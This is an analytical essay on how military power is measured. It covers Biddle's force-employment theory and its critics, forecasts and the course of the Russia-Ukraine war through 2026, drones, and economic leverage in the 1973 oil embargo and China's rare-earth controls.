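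The model includes speed because attackers who move slowly have time to scout, hide and suppress the defenders. Suppose an attacker advances at half a kilometre an hour and the defender's reserves need 12 hours to arrive. If the defence is 3 kilometres deep, the attacker gets through in 6 hours, before the reserves arrive. If it is 15 kilometres deep, the attacker needs 30 hours and the reserves arrive first. The attacker could speed up to 2 kilometres an hour and get through in seven and a half hours, but its troops would cross open ground with little scouting or covering fire. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out most of the model, but it shows why a commander can't overcome a deep defence just by ordering a faster advance.

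### Operation Michael and Operation Goodwood

Biddle looked for battles in which numbers or technology should have predicted the result well. The first was Operation Michael, a German attack on the British in northern France that began on 21 March 1918. Total forces on the Western Front were close to equal, and the Germans had hardly any tanks. For more than three years, machine guns and artillery had stopped nearly every attack there within a few kilometres. This time the Germans advanced about 65 kilometres in two weeks.

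German artillery fired for about five hours to stun and suppress the defenders, whereas earlier bombardments had often lasted days. Small assault groups followed and went around strongpoints. The British were trying to copy the German system of defence in depth but had not mastered it. They had too many men near the front, where the bombardment and first assault caught them, and too few farther back.

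The case is an imperfect test because the Germans heavily outnumbered the British Fifth Army, which took the worst of the attack, and thick fog hid the first German assault. Massing forces at the point of attack is part of the modern system, so Biddle can count the local advantage as good force employment, but numbers still mattered at that point on the front.

Operation Goodwood began on 18 July 1944, when three British armoured divisions attacked near the city of Caen in Normandy after about 2,000 bombers had struck the German positions. The British had many more tanks than the Germans opposite them and controlled the air, but in three days they advanced about 11 kilometres, lost several hundred tanks and didn't break through. Historians still argue about whether Bernard Montgomery, the British commander on the ground, had intended a breakthrough.

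The German defence was deep, with anti-tank guns in villages and on a ridge to the rear, and armoured reserves behind them. The bombers flattened the forward positions but missed many of the guns further back. British tanks advanced ahead of their infantry and crossed open fields within sight of those guns. According to Biddle's theory, the Germans had protected themselves from superior numbers and air power, while the British had exposed their tanks to a weaker enemy.

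Both cases are about battles, and good force employment doesn't guarantee victory in the war. This is Owens's main criticism of the book. He says most military historians think the German army fought better than its opponents in both world wars, but Allied material superiority and Germany's own strategic mistakes outweighed that advantage. Germany lost the First World War less than eight months after Operation Michael began.

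### The battle of 73 Easting

On 26 February 1991 a US cavalry regiment met a brigade of the Republican Guard in a sandstorm, near a line on the map called 73 Easting. The leading American unit, with 9 tanks and 12 Bradleys (lighter armoured vehicles), hit 37 T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles and about 600 men killed or wounded. Iraqi fire had destroyed one Bradley and killed one American. Friendly fire probably hit a second American vehicle.

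The Iraqis had made basic mistakes. They had piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging the tanks into the ground. The piles were easy to see on the flat desert and gave almost no protection. American crews watched shells pass through both the sand and the tank behind it.

Iraqi observation posts also gave no warning of the attack. After weeks of bombing, the Iraqis had learned to stay out of their vehicles, which were the main targets for aircraft. Many thought the first explosions were another air raid and took shelter. By the time they understood what was happening and ran back to their tanks, dozens of vehicles were burning. Coalition aircraft therefore helped the ground troops even where they had destroyed few tanks.

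Researchers had reconstructed the battle in great detail from surveys of the ground and interviews with the American soldiers. Analysts then simulated the battle on a computer many times with some of the facts changed. Biddle used these simulations to test whether skill and technology multiplied each other's effects. The table lists the results he reports.

| Iraqi positions | Iraqi warning | American forces | American vehicles lost |
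|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | None | As in 1991 | 2 |
| Well dug | Adequate | As in 1991 | Almost 50 |
| Well dug | None | As in 1991 | 5 |
| Poor | Adequate | As in 1991 | About 2 |
| Poor | Adequate | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Poor | None | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor | None | No thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
| Poor | None | Advance in a strung-out formation | More than 25 |

Better Iraqi positions and warning raised American losses far more together than separately. Better positions alone raised losses by 3 vehicles, and warning alone made almost no difference. The two combined raised losses by almost 50 vehicles, more than 70 percent of the American force. With good positions and warning, Iraqi tanks stayed out of sight until the Americans came close, so thermal sights couldn't detect them at long range, and the Iraqi crews were ready to fire.

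The value of the thermal sights also depended on whether the Iraqis had warning. Without the sights, the Americans lost 14 more vehicles if the Iraqis had no warning, but 37 more if they did. American skill mattered too. Even with all their technology and both Iraqi mistakes, the Americans lost more than ten times as many vehicles if they arrived in scattered groups that could not fire together.

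These results come from a computer simulation of one battle in flat desert. The simulation gave both sides American levels of skill, except for the mistakes Biddle put in. The figure of almost 50 vehicles therefore assumes that the crews using Iraqi equipment were as good as the Americans. An Iraqi army that had only dug better positions would have done much worse. The reruns are most useful for showing how one advantage can depend on another, and are less reliable as a forecast of losses.

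### The case for technology

Several analysts thought Biddle had underestimated the role of technology. Daryl Press argued that either skill or technology alone would have produced a rout. At the Burqan oil field, US Marines with older equipment beat off an Iraqi attack without loss. At Wadi al Batin, Iraqi tanks fought at close range and still failed to stop the M1A1s, whose armour Press considered nearly invulnerable. Other critics put more weight on air power, or on how much better the coalition understood what was happening on the battlefield.

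In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), Biddle replied that Burqan was mainly a defensive battle, and that skilled defenders have often repelled clumsy attacks with few losses. The surprise of 1991 was that the coalition could attack prepared positions again and again and lose so few people. At Wadi al Batin, the Iraqis had at least 76 T-72s, which scored between 4 and 11 hits at very short range. They still destroyed four M1A1s by hitting the side or rear, where the armour is thinner, and better gunners would presumably have destroyed more.

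Press and Biddle were partly answering different questions. Press thought the coalition would have won with older tanks, and he was very probably right. Biddle wanted to explain why the coalition lost so few soldiers, and his evidence on that question is better, because Israel had a large advantage in skill in 1967 and won easily, but with much heavier losses. Press's answer may be enough for a government that only wants to know whether it will win.

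### Statistical tests and economic development

The book also includes statistical tests on wars and battles since 1900. Biddle concluded that the usual measures of material strength predicted military outcomes no better than coin flips. Souva's later results were less pessimistic, as the side with more weapons won about 80 percent of bilateral wars. Biddle's battle data had no direct record of how well troops dug in or used covering fire, so the tests could show that material measures predicted outcomes badly, but not that force employment would predict them better.

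Beckley (2010), in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, called the comparison unfair. Biddle had used total resources to predict the loss-exchange ratio, which is the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's. This ratio measures how well each soldier fights, but a big country can win despite an unfavorable ratio by accepting huge losses.

Beckley used data on 381 battles that Biddle and Stephen Long had corrected for an earlier study, which found that education and culture affected the loss-exchange ratio. He added GDP per person for the 223 battles with complete data. Income had a strong effect, while education and most cultural differences no longer had a clear one. By his estimate, an attacker with twice the defender's income per person suffers roughly a quarter fewer casualties for each one it inflicts than an attacker with the same income per person as the defender.

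Rich countries can build and repair better equipment, and Beckley argues that their forces are also more skilled. They can afford to let soldiers train with real weapons, and they have more people who know how to manage large organizations. By contrast, the engine of the Soviet T-62 tank reportedly wore out in 500 hours or less. The Soviet army kept such weapons in storage and brought them out for exercises only once or twice a year, so its crews had little practice.

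If Beckley is right, analysts can estimate much of an army's skill from its country's economy. This would support his later method of multiplying GDP by GDP per person. It would also explain, without reference to Iraqi politics, why American and British troops fought better than Iraqi troops.

The evidence has important limits. The battles come from only 18 of the century's 46 wars between states, and 85 percent of the battles involve the United States, Germany or Israel, which all had effective armies and were often richer than their opponents. Adding income to the analysis raised the share of variation explained from 42 to 46 percent, leaving more than half unexplained. When Beckley measured development by energy use or steel production per person, its effect was no longer statistically clear once he took culture into account.

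Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz tested the modern system more directly in *What Determines Military Victory?* (2012). They examined how armies fought in the decisive battles of a range of wars and found that armies that used the modern system more fully were more likely to win. This was an advance on using income or education as a stand-in for tactics. But they chose the decisive battles knowing how each war had ended, and recorded only who won. A record of victories alone would include the major battle China won in its 1979 war with Vietnam, for example, but would leave out the heavy losses that led it not to march on Hanoi.

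Researchers also have to judge tactics from histories written after the battle. A historian who knows that an army lost may be quicker to notice its badly placed trenches. A fairer test would have people judge each army's methods without knowing who won, though this would be hard to arrange for famous wars.

### Rulers who keep their armies unskilled

Beckley found that armies did worse if their countries had recently had more coups than their opponents. But he warned that this was a poor test of relations between rulers and soldiers. A country may have no coups because its ruler has deliberately made the army too weak and divided to attempt one.

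The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge studied how dictators manage their armies in *The Dictator's Army* (2015). Much of what makes an army effective also makes it dangerous to the government. Officers who train together in large units learn to act together, and those who can make their own decisions do not need to wait for the ruler's orders. A ruler who fears a coup may therefore promote officers for loyalty, restrict training, centralize command and stop units from communicating with each other. A ruler who worries more about foreign enemies has reason to do the opposite.

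In the first years of Iraq's war with Iran, which began in 1980, Saddam Hussein kept tight control of his officers, and the army fought badly. In early 1986 Iran captured the Faw peninsula, on Iraq's short coastline. The danger of defeat then persuaded Saddam to give some commanders more freedom, promote more capable officers and let the Republican Guard rehearse large operations. In April 1988 Iraqi forces retook Faw in less than two days.

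Iraq hadn't become rich or changed its culture in those two years, so Beckley's variables don't easily explain the improvement. Iraq did have other advantages in 1988, including chemical weapons and an exhausted opponent. It also planned the Faw attack well in advance, so the attack required less improvisation than fighting the US Army did in 1991. The case still shows that a ruler's decisions can change an army's skill much faster than economic growth can.

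Talmadge also compared the two Vietnams. South Vietnam was richer and received modern American weapons, but its leaders feared coups and managed most of the army to prevent them. One of its divisions, whose officers had more freedom to train and lead it properly, fought much better than most others. North Vietnam's leaders had little fear of a coup and built a more effective army. Economic development may raise the level of military skill a country could reach, but politics affects how much of that skill the ruler allows the army to develop.

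### Measuring skill before the battle

This research answers part of Baldwin's complaint about explanations based on lack of skill, because analysts can look for many of Biddle's variables before the fighting starts. Aerial photographs can show whether tanks are dug into the ground or sitting behind piles of sand, how deep a defence is, and where its reserves are. Records of promotions and exercises can show whether a ruler is following the practices that Talmadge describes. Analysts can then measure skill as a step between resources and results, and test forecasts based on it against what happens.

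At least one analyst, the political scientist John Mearsheimer, made such a forecast. In newspaper articles in January and early February 1991, he correctly predicted a quick victory with fewer than 1,000 American casualties. Much of his reasoning was about how the Iraqis would fight. He argued that their army was not prepared for mobile tank battles and that its reserves were too far forward to stop a breakthrough. He also cited American equipment and air power, so he did not rely on skill alone.

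Force employment has a less encouraging record overall. The Dupuy Institute notes that, by Biddle's own account, earlier predictions based on it had done poorly. *Blitzkrieg reconsidered?* (2015) applied his formal model to the five-day war between Russia and Georgia in 2008 and found that it did not fit the outcome. The paper suggests that morale and unit cohesion also matter, and these are harder to observe from outside. Even some failures of technique are hard to see in advance, since a photograph can show an observation post but not whether the soldiers in it will report an attack.

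Biddle also limited his theory to fighting for territory in medium- and high-intensity land wars. In 2003 American and British forces defeated the Iraqi army and took Baghdad in about three weeks, but the United States then spent years fighting insurgents. An estimate of how well troops use cover and artillery would have been much more useful for the invasion than for the occupation.

In 1991 the coalition had suitable resources for driving an army out of Kuwait, and its troops used them well. Iraq used its own forces poorly, which helps explain why coalition losses were so low. It does less to explain why Iraq lost Kuwait, because even a skilled Iraqi army would probably have lost in the end to an enemy with far greater resources. But a skilled army might have killed thousands more coalition soldiers, and a credible prospect of such losses might have changed some votes in the US Senate,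 which authorized the war by only 52 to 47.

It is less clear that Saddam used his army badly for his own purposes. In March 1991 large uprisings broke out in the south and north of Iraq. The loyal units that had survived the war, including much of the Republican Guard, crushed them, and Saddam stayed in power for another twelve years.

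## Russia and Ukraine since 2022

On 24 February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine from the north, east and south. Many Western analysts expected Russia to win within days or weeks, and some compared its army with the American army that reached Baghdad in 2003. Ukraine's government survived, and the two armies are still fighting. Because so many analysts published forecasts, the war is a good test of how well people can judge resources and skill before the fighting starts.

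### The balance of forces and the forecasts

The table compares the two countries just before the invasion. The historian Hew Strachan gives the military numbers in a foreword reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2024). The other figures are rounded from public statistics for 2021, including those of the World Bank and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

| Measure | Russia | Ukraine | Ratio |
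|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 144 million | 41 million | 3.5 to 1 |
| GDP | $1.8 trillion | $0.2 trillion | 9 to 1 |
| Military spending | $66 billion | $6 billion | 11 to 1 |
| Active troops | 900,000 | 209,000 | 4.3 to 1 |
| Reservists | 2 million | 900,000 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Combat aircraft | 1,857 | 160 | 12 to 1 |
| Russian troops at the border, against all active Ukrainian troops | 175,000 | 209,000 | 0.8 to 1 |

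The gap in tanks and guns was similar to the gap in troops. Beckley's proxy for net resources, GDP multiplied by GDP per person, puts Russia ahead by about 24 to 1. Only the last row favours Ukraine. It compares the force Russia had gathered by the end of 2021 with the army it was about to attack, and many forecasters paid little attention to that comparison.

In *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien examined 181 pieces of analysis, mostly by think tanks and major news outlets, and found a remarkable consensus that Russia would win quickly. One analyst wrote that Russia could do "almost anything" militarily in Ukraine, and another that the war might be over in about a day. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall in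 72 hours.

Besides counting tanks, the forecasters tried to judge the quality of the Russian army, and most rated it highly. They cited reforms that began after the army's poor performance in Georgia in 2008, new aircraft, a shift from conscripts to paid volunteers, and combat experience in Syria. But Russian pilots in Syria had mostly bombed people who could not shoot them down, and the army's big exercises in 2017 and 2021 followed scripts with few obstacles. This evidence could not show whether Russian officers were able to coordinate tanks, infantry and aircraft against a capable enemy.

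According to Cohen and O'Brien, analysts seldom discussed corruption in the Russian army or its supply system. They wrote even less about Ukraine, and major think tanks published fewer than five reports on a possible war from the Ukrainian side. Ukraine had rebuilt its army after a bloody defeat at Ilovaisk in August 2014. It had trained a corps of sergeants, given junior commanders more freedom and doubled its number of artillery battalions. New software for directing guns cut artillery units' deployment time by 80 percent.

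Some people knew about these changes before the war, but their information about Ukrainian skill did not reach the people making the estimates. Western soldiers had been training Ukrainians for years, and a few retired generals, such as Ben Hodges, were much more hopeful than the think tanks. Strachan writes that British officials filed the trainers' reports under defence engagement and did not use them to judge how well Ukraine would fight.

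Russia specialists defended themselves in several ways. War on the Rocks' *Start with the Political* (2022) blamed the failure on Moscow's false political assumptions and warned against sweeping conclusions about the Russian military. A 2022 summary from CNAS, another Washington think tank, of a discussion among specialists called the war plan lunacy. The plan ignored Russia's own doctrine and had no single commander. On this view, the army was roughly as good as analysts had thought, but President Vladimir Putin wasted it.

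Cohen and O'Brien reply that the army's supply problems, and the tactics that exposed its columns to ambush, would have hurt it under any plan. They also found no evidence that the generals had objected to attacking in so many places. A better plan would probably have gained Russia more ground. But the Russian state produced both the army and the plan, so an estimate of its power should have included the chance of a bad plan, as Baldwin argued about skill in general.

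The forecasts may also have affected the war. In January 2022 some analysts argued that American weapons would make no difference, because Russia would win before the Ukrainians could learn to use them. Cohen and O'Brien think this pessimism held back aid. If so, estimates of power can be partly self-fulfilling, because governments are reluctant to arm a country they expect to lose.

### The advance on Kyiv

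Russia's plan depended on speed. On the first day, airborne troops landed at Hostomel airport, less than 10 kilometres from Kyiv, to open the way for reinforcements. Ukrainian national guardsmen, and then regular units, held them back for a day. By the time Russian columns arrived and took the airport, the fighting had damaged it.

The ground attack then stalled. In *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (2026), Salinas and LeVay describe units that outran their supplies and tanks that had no infantry to protect them. Marshes and thawing ground kept vehicles on the roads, where small groups of Ukrainians with anti-tank missiles could ambush them. Despite its huge advantage in numbers, the Russian air force never destroyed Ukraine's air defences. By early April, Russia had withdrawn from the whole area around Kyiv.

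In the south, the same army did much better. It took the city of Kherson in about a week and occupied a strip of land connecting Russia to Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014. In less than five weeks Russia seized roughly 115,000 square kilometres of Ukraine, according to CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure* (2026), and by the end of April it had lost more than 35,000 of those square kilometres. National resource totals cannot explain why the invasion succeeded in one region and failed in another in the same month.

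Russia failed at Kyiv largely because it used its forces poorly, but it also had too few soldiers to control a hostile country. Military planners often assume that controlling a hostile population takes about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 people. For all of Ukraine, that would have been about 820,000 soldiers, more than four times as many as Russia had at the border. The plan made sense only if most Ukrainians accepted a new government. If they resisted, even a well-led army the size of Russia's could have captured Kyiv and still been unable to control the country.

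Ukraine called up several hundred thousand people in the first months of the war. Putin, who called the war a "special military operation", avoided mobilization until September 2022. Although Russia had the larger population, Ukraine had more soldiers in some places. In September Ukrainian troops broke through a thinly held part of the front near Kharkiv, and in November Russia gave up the city of Kherson.

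### The 2023 counteroffensive

In June 2023 Ukraine tried to break through in the south and cut the land route to Crimea. It had new brigades with German tanks and American armoured vehicles. Its army had just won two large victories, and some of its supporters expected a third. After five months it had advanced about 17 kilometres and was still far from the sea.

Biddle explains both Ukraine's victories in 2022 and its failure in 2023 by how deep and well prepared Russia's defences were, in line with his theory of the modern system. His *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum* describes the Russian defences at Kyiv, Kharkiv and Kherson in 2022 as shallow, poorly prepared or badly supplied. By late spring 2023 the Russians had built deep defences in the south, with minefields, trenches and anti-tank obstacles. For more than a century, attackers have found such defences very hard to break through.

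This is good evidence for the theory, because the Russian army had the same enemy and similar weapons in both years. Biddle had published the theory in 2004, so he did not invent it to fit the result. But Russia also had more soldiers, because Putin had called up 300,000 reservists, and a shorter line to defend after the retreat from Kherson. Many of the Ukrainian brigades were new and had trained together only briefly. Digging and extra men both helped to stop the offensive, and this one case cannot show how much each contributed.

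### The war of attrition

After the counteroffensive, the resource count again favoured Russia, since the larger country can replace its losses for longer in a long war. By 2025 some policymakers said that Russia held "all the cards". CSIS (2025) disputed this by measuring how fast Russian troops advanced. Around Kharkiv they gained an average of 50 metres a day, less than the 80 metres a day that British and French troops gained at the Somme in 1916. Russia needed almost two years to advance the 50 kilometres from Avdiivka to Pokrovsk, which it captured in January 2026.

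Small drones now watch both sides constantly. The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers into a target using the drone's camera. Within 20 to 40 kilometres of the front, almost anything that moves in the open is in danger. In ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, the analyst Rob Lee describes Ukrainian infantry who live in holes or cellars for months, get their food and ammunition by drone, and sometimes walk 25 kilometres to reach their positions. Russian soldiers attack a few at a time, trying to slip between these positions.

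Which side a long war favors depends heavily on the ratio of casualties. CSIS estimates that by June 2026 Russia had suffered 1.4 million casualties, counting dead, wounded and missing, and Ukraine between 525,000 and 625,000. Russia's casualties were more than twice Ukraine's, but it started with 3.5 times the population. At that ratio, a longer war favored Russia, because its casualties amounted to about 1 percent of its population and Ukraine's to about 1.4 percent.

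CSIS estimates that the ratio of Russian to Ukrainian casualties rose to nearly eight to one in the first half of 2026, well above the 3.5 to one at which both countries lose the same share of their people. Russia was losing 30,000 to 34,000 soldiers a month and recruiting about 27,000. These are estimates of numbers that both governments hide, and some of the wounded return to duty. But if they are roughly right, Russia's larger population no longer guaranteed that it would outlast Ukraine.

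The front has also stopped moving in Russia's favour. In April and May 2026 Russia lost about 400 square kilometres more than it gained, its first monthly net losses since August 2024. It had net losses again in September and October (Cole, 2026, *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted*). The newsletter Jomini of the West recorded another net loss for the last week of November and judged it very likely that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas, Ukraine's eastern industrial region, had run out of strength (2026, *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*). But the changes are small, and Ukraine is nowhere near driving the Russians out.

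### Drones and the value of skill

In *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), an article for Military Times, Biddle argues that the war extends old trends. Germany lost 113 percent of its tanks in 1943 alone, counting replacements, and few people called the tank obsolete then, as many did after Russia and Ukraine each lost more than half of their original tanks in eighteen months. He also estimated that Ukrainian artillery, even with drones to find targets, caused about eight casualties per hundred shells, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. Armies had adapted by spreading out, hiding and jamming the signals that guide precise weapons.

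The estimate relies on Ukraine's count of Russian casualties. If that count was twice the true number, the estimate would fall to four casualties per hundred shells, which would support Biddle's argument. The bigger problem is that his data end in the summer of 2023, before drones replaced artillery as the main cause of death.

Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, takes the opposite view in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026). He argues that armies can now use precise weapons, once scarce and expensive, by the million. Ukraine reportedly made 4 million drones in 2025. He says Ukraine's drone units have about a fifth of its personnel but cause more than 80 percent of enemy casualties. In ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War*, Lee warns that such percentages often have no clear source, but several estimates attribute most losses to drones.

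Drones make dispersion, one of the protections in Biddle's theory, less effective. Unlike a shell, an FPV drone chases one person or vehicle, so spreading out does little to protect troops if the enemy has enough drones to target each of them. Hiding still works. A Ukrainian officer told the Institute for the Study of War that 30 to 40 Russians at a time could slip into Pokrovsk in fog or rain, but no more than 10 in clear weather.

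Salinas and LeVay once thought drones were revolutionary, but now think they dominate because the Russian army manoeuvres so badly. They compare drones to medieval cavalry, which in their view dominated because states could no longer train good infantry. They argue that a more skilled army would move fast enough to overrun the drone pilots. They may be right, but no army has done this against drones in the numbers now in use, and Ukraine's better units have not broken through either.

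Ukraine's surprise attack on the Russian region of Kursk in August 2024 is the closest test of Biddle's claim that the depth of the defence matters more than the newest weapon. Drones were already common, but the border defences were weak, and Ukrainian troops took hundreds of square kilometres within two weeks, which supports the claim. Russia had recovered nearly all of the land by the following spring, and both sides have many more drones now.

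Skill still matters in a war fought with drones. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, from the British defence institute RUSI, studies a small group of Ukrainian units that have had far more success than the rest by combining drones with other weapons. A later RUSI comment, *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, attributes Ukraine's recent improvement more to better coordination of drones, infantry and artillery than to the drones themselves. Biddle's general point, that how an army uses its weapons matters a great deal, therefore holds up better than his 2023 figures. But the skills an army needs now include flying drones, jamming them, hiding from them and changing methods every few months.

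Drones also change which resources an analyst should count. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) draws on the equations of Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who modelled combat in 1916. His best-known equation covers battles in which every soldier can fire at any enemy. A side's strength then equals the effectiveness of each shooter multiplied by the square of the number of shooters, so an army outnumbered three to one wins only if each of its shooters is more than nine times as effective as the enemy's. Russia has more soldiers, but if drones do most of the shooting, the number of drones and pilots matters more. The Institute for the Study of War estimates that Russia made about two million FPV drones in 2025, and Ukraine may have been the larger power by this measure.

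### Foreign aid and the resource count

The table of pre-war resources quickly became out of date. By the Kiel Institute's count, other countries committed about €130 billion in military aid to Ukraine in the first three years, many times Ukraine's pre-war defence budget. Ukraine also spent a third of its GDP on defence in 2024, while foreign money helped pay for other government spending. The Stockholm institute puts Russian military spending that year at $149 billion and Ukrainian spending at $65 billion. Russia's lead in military spending had fallen from 11 to 1 before the war to about 2.3 to 1, even without counting donated weapons.

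Some of the most useful help hardly appears in such totals. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, calls access to US satellite surveillance and to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, a decisive advantage for Ukraine. Russian units also used Starlink until SpaceX restricted their access in early 2026, which probably made it harder for Russia to control its troops. Russia has also had foreign help, including North Korean soldiers and shells, Iranian drone designs and Chinese electronics.

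Aid cannot explain why Kyiv held out, because most of it came later. The Ukrainians who stopped the first attack used mainly upgraded Soviet weapons and some Western anti-tank missiles. Resolve and skill therefore mattered most in the first weeks, and they also helped persuade other governments to send the additional aid that kept Ukraine in the war. An analyst who counts aid and resolve as separate causes will miss the effect of resolve on aid.

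### Russia's separate aims

Russia's record differs greatly from one aim to another, so calling the country simply strong or weak would be misleading. It helps to assess each aim separately, as with the American tasks in Vietnam.

Russia has failed to change Ukraine's government. Putin wanted to annex the country or install an ally in Kyiv, but President Volodymyr Zelensky is still in office. The invasion probably backfired, since it strengthened Ukrainian identity and turned many people who had been friendly to Russia against it.

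The result on neutrality is less clear. Russia demanded that Ukraine never join NATO, and Ukraine has not joined. But it was not close to joining in 2021, so its absence today does not show that the war kept it out. Finland and Sweden had stayed out of NATO throughout the Cold War, and they joined in 2023 and 2024 because of the invasion. This is what Dahl called negative power, since Russia moved both countries in the opposite direction from the one it wanted.

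Russia had more success in limiting what NATO's members did. They sent weapons but no combat troops, and for a long time they held back their longest-range missiles or restricted their use. Fear of nuclear war was a major reason. Strachan thinks that Putin was unlikely to use nuclear weapons, partly because China had warned him not to, and that the US government frightened itself. Even if the US overestimated the threat, Russia still influenced NATO's decisions by making it.

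Russia has gained a great deal of territory but suffered enormous losses. It holds about 118,000 square kilometres, a fifth of Ukraine. Its net gain since February 2022 is about 75,000 square kilometres, roughly a third less than it had seized in the first five weeks of the invasion. This gain is clearly achieved control, since Ukraine would not otherwise have given up the land.

Russia has not been able to use this control of land to gain Ukraine's consent. In November 2026, negotiators from both countries met in Abu Dhabi for their first talks since February and agreed in principle to exchange 1,000 prisoners each. Russia still demanded that Ukraine withdraw from the parts of the Donbas that Russian troops have failed to capture, and Ukraine refused. *The current approach to peace talks won't end Russia's war in 2027* (Dixon and Beznosiuk, 2026) reports that the Russian negotiators said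 they had no authority even to discuss halting attacks on Ukraine's power grid.

Ukraine has not been able to impose its terms either. Zelensky has said he would accept a ceasefire along the present front without recognizing Russia's annexations (Meanwhile in Ukraine, *Ukraine Is Ready for a Front-Line Ceasefire. What Stands in the Way?*, 2026). Moscow rejects this and opposes the European troops who would help guard the line. In early December, European, Ukrainian and American officials met to agree on a common position for the next talks, and the European Commission declared them "fully aligned" (Fenbert, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*, 2026).

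## The 1973 oil embargo and China's rare-earth export controls

Countries that supply an essential material sometimes achieve much more than one would expect from their resources, whereas the United States achieved much less in Vietnam. In October 1973 a group of Arab states cut oil exports to pressure the United States, Western Europe and Japan, all far stronger by almost any resource measure. In April 2025 China began restricting exports of seven rare-earth metals and the magnets that contain them. The US Geological Survey estimates that the United States had imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024. Within two months of the restrictions, car factories in America, Europe and Japan had stopped work for lack of magnets.

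In 1973, the Arab exporters had few sources of power apart from oil. China was a great power by any measure in 2025, but it was surprising how much harm it could do by restricting rare-earth exports, a tiny part of its trade.

### Dependence as the cost of going without

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) explains how trade creates influence. A country would lose its gains from trade if the trade stopped, so a partner that can stop the trade can threaten it with that loss. Baldwin similarly defines dependence by how much a party would lose by giving up a relationship. Importing a lot of sand does not make a country dependent on the seller, because it can easily buy sand elsewhere, and neither does importing caviar, because people can do without it.

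In an invented example, a country makes a million cars a year. Each car contains $50 of foreign magnets and brings the country $10,000 in wages and profits. The country also imports clothing worth a hundred times as much as the magnets. Foreign suppliers then stop selling it magnets and clothing for three months.

| | Magnets | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly imports | $50 million | $5 billion |
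| Three months' imports | $12.5 million | $1.25 billion |
| The buyer's response | Uses up one month's stock, then makes no cars for two months | Buys from other countries at prices 10 percent higher |
| Cost to the buyer | About $1.7 billion | $125 million |

The magnets are worth a hundredth as much as the clothing, but losing them costs the country 13 times more. The magnet seller gives up only $12.5 million in sales, so it can hold out for a long time.

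Dependence also changes with time and preparation. A six-month stock of magnets would cost $25 million and prevent the loss completely. If engineers could design a magnet-free motor that added $300 to the price of a car, a stoppage could cost at most $300 million a year once that motor was in production.

The cost of going without the magnets also limits what the seller can demand. A government facing a loss of $1.7 billion might cancel a tariff it values at $500 million, but it would probably refuse to abandon an ally if it valued the alliance at $20 billion. The seller can therefore use the magnets to influence the tariff but not the alliance.

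### The Arab exporters' demands

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Later that month Arab oil producers stopped shipments to the United States and the Netherlands, which they considered supporters of Israel. Most of them also cut their total output and promised to cut it by another 5 percent every month until Israel met their demands. *The Power of Oil* (Licklider, 1988) lists three demands: that Israel return the land it had captured in 1967, grant the Palestinians their "legitimate rights" and accept a change in the status of Jerusalem.

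Only the United States had much influence over Israel, so the exporters wanted European countries and Japan to put pressure on Washington as well as change their own policies. They had good reason to expect results. The New Statesman noted at the time that three quarters of Western Europe's oil came from the Middle East, and that Japan depended even more on the region. Factories and cars could not quickly switch to another fuel, and countries used too much oil to store more than a limited supply.

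Licklider studied how five governments responded, using interviews and a history of each country's policy from 1967 to 1982.

| Country | Treatment by the exporters | What the government did | What it did not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Embargo | Mediated between Israel and its neighbours | Stop arming Israel |
| Netherlands | Embargo | Signed a European statement calling on Israel to end its occupation | Make further concessions when the embargo continued |
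| Britain | "Friendly" | Refused to let the US use British bases to resupply Israel, and refused to share oil with the Dutch | Change its Middle East policy, which already leaned towards the Arabs |
| Japan | "Nonfriendly", then "friendly" | Threatened to reconsider its policy towards Israel, and promised Arab states up to $3.3 billion in aid | Break relations or end trade with Israel |
| Canada | Embargo, then "neutral" | Abstained on a UN resolution about the Palestinians that it had opposed a year earlier | Support the Arab position fully |

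He concluded that the oil weapon had little or no short-term effect on these countries' policies on the Arab-Israeli conflict. The Dutch foreign minister had recommended almost the same change a year before the embargo. Japan kept its threat vague and never carried it out, and many of its promises of aid seem to have come to nothing. Canada depended on Middle Eastern oil less than any other rich country but moved towards the Arab position unusually fast, so dependence doesn't explain the differences well. Refusing bases mattered more because it made the American airlift to Israel harder.

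Licklider uses a distinction by the peace researcher Håkan Wiberg to explain why such heavy dependence on oil led to so little change in policy. A sanction has to deny the target a product, the shortage has to damage the target's economy, and the damage has to make its leaders change policy. If each step has an even chance, a sanction will succeed one time in eight. In 1973 the last step was the hardest. No prominent politician in the five countries seems to have changed position on the Arab-Israeli conflict during the crisis. The Dutch parliament had at least seven parties, and none blamed the government for bringing on the embargo by favouring Israel.

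The exporters saw the dispute as being about Israel, but their threat also made it, for the governments they threatened, a dispute about whether foreigners could dictate their policy. Licklider criticizes the usual practice of describing a power relationship by a single scope because the two sides may not be arguing about the same thing.

### American policy during the embargo

Historians disagree most about the effect on the United States. In January 1974 Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, negotiated an agreement under which Israeli troops pulled back from the Suez Canal. The exporters lifted the embargo on the United States in March. According to *Saudi Position on Lifting the Oil Embargo*, a declassified note on the CIA's website, the Saudis had begun to talk seriously of easing the embargo once this pullback was complete, provided it was a step towards total withdrawal. The US State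 Department's Office of the Historian writes of the "success" of the embargo and says it fundamentally altered the strategic situation.

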